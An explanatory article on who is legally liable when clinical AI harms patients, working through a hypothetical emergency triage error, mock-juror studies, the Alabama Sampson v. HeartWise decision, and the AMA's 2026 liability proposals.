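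Under current law, most of the burden falls on physicians and hospitals, according to Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois. Her team held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union, who generally accepted that the final responsibility was theirs. Most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability without a clear defect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, thinks courts around the country are moving in the other direction and concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. But Hilbert seems to be describing AI in general, and in medicine a licensed professional nearly always stands between the software and the patient.

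### A triage tool that under-rates a patient

Suppose an emergency department uses an AI tool to sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency. A 58-year-old woman who is having a heart attack comes in with nausea and an aching jaw, and the tool puts her at level 4, "less urgent". Who is liable depends heavily on what the physician knew and did.

**The physician follows the tool.** After reading the patient's symptoms and seeing the tool's rating, the physician leaves her in the queue. She waits three hours and suffers heart damage that earlier treatment would probably have prevented. Nausea and jaw pain are known signs of a heart attack, so her lawyer can argue that a reasonable physician would have moved her up whatever the software advised. The rating helps explain the mistake but is a weak defense. If the hospital employs the physician, it is also liable for the mistake. Whether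 the software's maker is liable depends on whether the patient can show a defect, such as a design that systematically underrates the urgency of women with less typical symptoms.

**The physician overrides the tool.** This time the physician moves her to level 2 and she recovers. She has no claim because she wasn't injured. But she takes the department's only free bed, so a man whom the tool had correctly rated as urgent waits longer and is permanently disabled by a stroke. His lawyer will find a log entry showing that the physician overrode the software to put someone else first. The physician should win because the override was reasonable, but notes explaining the reason for it will help a lot. Medical Economics advises physicians to write down why they disagree with a tool.

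**The physician never sees the inputs.** The tool relies on an outdated diagnosis of heartburn in the woman's record, and a blood test hasn't come back. The physician sees only a ranked list of patients and meets her after three hours. It is hard to say what this physician did wrong. The natural defendants are the hospital, which set up a queue that nobody checked, and the maker, which sold a tool that didn't flag the missing test. But each can blame the other, and the woman has to prove what went wrong inside a system she has never seen.

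| What the physician does | Physician's risk | Hospital's risk | Maker's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rating | High, because the symptoms were visible | High if it employs the physician | Depends on proof of a defect |
| Overrides it, and another patient is harmed | Low if the reason is sound and on record | Follows the physician's, plus any fault in staffing | Very low |
| Never sees the inputs | Low | High, for the way it set up the queue | Higher than in the other cases, but hard to prove |

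The third situation is realistic. Bettelheim reports that legal and medical experts worry that triage systems could misjudge a case without the attending doctor knowing. The AMA has raised a related concern that a tool could base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician couldn't verify what information it used.

### Blame for following and blame for ignoring

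Physicians fear being held liable whether or not they use AI. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that relying on AI too heavily may look careless today, while not using it could come to look negligent. An AMA brief on state policy lists liability for the "use or non-use" of AI among its main concerns.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the two risks aren't equal. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who was sued after missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The versions differed only in what participants learned about an AI tool. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

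| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

Participants were clearly harsher on a radiologist who had ignored a correct warning. But they were no harsher on one whose AI had made the same mistake than on one who had no AI. This suggests that jurors in the triage example would treat the physician who followed the tool much like one who had underestimated the urgency of the woman's case without it.

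A physician who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to act on every alarm, including false ones, which would lead to more unnecessary tests for patients. The last row suggests a partial remedy. When participants learned how often the tool raised false alarms, the added blame for ignoring it disappeared for the brain bleed, but the drop for cancer was small enough that it could be due to chance. Physicians can use this defence only if vendors disclose their tools' error rates.

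An earlier experiment also found that agreeing with an AI can reduce a physician's perceived liability. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a case in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Physicians who accepted advice to give standard care were judged less liable than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly reduce perceived liability.

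Both experiments used short written cases, with no expert witnesses or jury deliberation. A real jury would hear the patient's lawyer argue that the physician had handed over their judgement to a machine, which might make following the tool look worse than it did in the experiments. Simon also doubts that courts will soon accept an AI's output as proof of what a physician should have known, because that would require treating the AI itself as the standard of care.

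### The Alabama heart-screening case

As of October 2025, Srivastava knew of no US malpractice case in which AI was central. The closest precedent in the current debate is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court decision available on FindLaw. The software in that case compared test results with fixed protocols and labelled each result normal or abnormal. It may not have been AI in the modern sense, but the legal questions are much the same.

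Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had recently died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic, owned by two family physicians, ran a set of tests under licence from HeartWise, a company in Texas. Clinic staff sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff entered them into software and returned a report that listed the heart ultrasound as normal. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. Seventeen days later he collapsed and died of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a different congenital heart condition.

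One of the physicians testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. He believed that HeartWise received only the measurements, not the images. Yet software had labelled the heart normal. The case resembles the triage example, in which the physician never sees the inputs.

Sampson's widow argued that HeartWise owed patients a duty of care because a mistake in its report could foreseeably injure them. She relied on an earlier Alabama case about a child electrocuted by a vending machine, in which the court let a claim against the distributor go to a jury. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, a tool whose results the doctor interprets.

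The court sided with HeartWise on negligence for several reasons. The licence left decisions about care to the clinic, so interpreting scans and referring patients to a cardiologist were the physicians' job. HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and having accurate protocols, but the widow hadn't alleged a failure in either and had no evidence of one. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic, because the programme suited people in their fifties and should never have been used to screen a 29-year-old. Finally, her complaints concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and she had conceded that the statute didn't apply to HeartWise.

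HeartWise escaped liability partly because the alleged errors were medical and HeartWise wasn't a medical provider. That should worry patients, because as software takes over more medical judgement, they could be hurt by a decision that wasn't made by anyone with a legal duty to them.

But the court also revived a fraud claim against the developer, HeartWise, because a jury could find that Sampson had relied on the company's website when he chose the clinic. Bettelheim writes that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors, but doesn't mention the fraud claim. HeartWise had promised in a brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", yet it insisted in court that its programme didn't diagnose anything. Any vendor that advertises a tool as able to diagnose patients but licenses it only as an aid risks the same kind of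 claim.

The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its physicians, but only on procedural grounds, because the trial judge had dismissed them without a request from those defendants. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether the physicians had been careless. It also left open the question that matters most for AI, which is whether a developer would be liable for faulty protocols.

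### What the AMA proposed in October and November 2026

The AMA has opposed new liability for physicians for some time. In 2024 federal health officials finalised a rule requiring physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination caused by algorithms. AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* states that the association supports the ban on such discrimination but strongly opposes new liability for physicians who use AI.

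On 29 October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief on who should be accountable for clinical AI. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes it as building on the association's recent governance guidance. The brief gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's main argument that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. The brief is a lobbying position with no legal force, although Vaidya's headline reads as if the law had changed.

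The brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). This is sensible because if a vendor can pass the cost of its mistakes to a hospital by contract, a court's division of fault makes little difference to the vendor, and the vendor has less reason to fix the software.

Two weeks later the AMA went further. Bettelheim reports that it adopted a policy calling for federal and state laws that would:

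- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended
- make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product
- oblige AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data

The third demand looks the least controversial, and the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues gives physicians a self-interested reason to want it. California already requires some disclosure about training data under Assembly Bill 2013, but a physician can't learn from a description of the training data how often the tool is wrong.

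The first demand depends heavily on the meaning of "as intended", and the maker decides what its product is for. If the instructions require the physician to verify every output independently, a physician who accepts a wrong answer hasn't used the tool as intended and loses the protection in the cases where it would matter. Makers of clinical decision software already have a reason to write such instructions, because their products can escape FDA regulation only if physicians can review the basis for a recommendation. But if "as intended" means only using the tool on the right kind of patient, the law would protect the physician who read about the woman's jaw pain and did nothing.

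### Who pays if physicians don't

Suppose the woman in the triage example wins $2 million, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the physician, 20% to the hospital and 30% to the maker. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the physician owes $1 million, the hospital $400,000 and the maker $600,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the maker, the hospital also pays the maker's share, for a total of $1 million.

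If a law protecting the physician simply removes the physician's share, the woman receives $1 million instead of $2 million. If the law transfers that share to the maker, she still receives the full amount, provided the maker can pay. A start-up with a few customers may not be able to, so the AMA's insurance requirement is essential to its plan. A legislature that protected physicians without requiring the insurance would leave patients worse off.

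Patients could also be worse off if they have to bring a product claim instead of a malpractice claim. In a malpractice case, another physician can testify that jaw pain should have prompted a heart test. In a product case, the patient may need experts to show what was wrong with the design of an opaque model, which costs more and may fail. However, patients might recover more in a product case, because many states cap some malpractice damages and those caps often don't apply to manufacturers.

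Developers can fairly object that they can't stop a clinic from using their product on the wrong patients, as Sampson's clinic apparently did, and that making them pay for such mistakes would raise prices without making anyone more careful. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring AI, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to find from outside. Although that position is only about monitoring, it suggests that hospitals won't welcome the AMA's plan to hold them liable for the tools they require. They could respond by calling the tools optional while still expecting everyone to use them. But if the tools were truly optional, physicians would get the right to opt out that most of them wanted in 2024.

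The other worry is that physicians who can't be sued will check less. Fear of a lawsuit is a crude way to encourage care, and checking isn't a reliable safeguard, since physicians in the Pakistani trial missed planted errors even after 20 hours of training. But checking catches some mistakes and doesn't burden the patient. A maker can correct an error for every future patient at once, which is a good reason to increase makers' liability, but not to exempt a physician who ignored an obvious symptom.

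A narrower rule would protect physicians only from errors they couldn't reasonably have detected. Malpractice law already provides much of this protection, since a physician who acted reasonably isn't liable. A statute could add a way to dismiss the physician from the lawsuit early. Without one, the physician who never saw the triage tool's inputs would probably win at trial, but only after years of stress and legal fees.

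Insurance covers much of that cost for now. Srivastava said in 2025 that The Doctors Company had no exclusion for AI and would still defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim. Some other insurers were adding terms for practices that rely heavily on AI, often limiting coverage to uses approved by the FDA. Physicians have reason to read these terms closely, because an AI scribe or research assistant may have no FDA approval.
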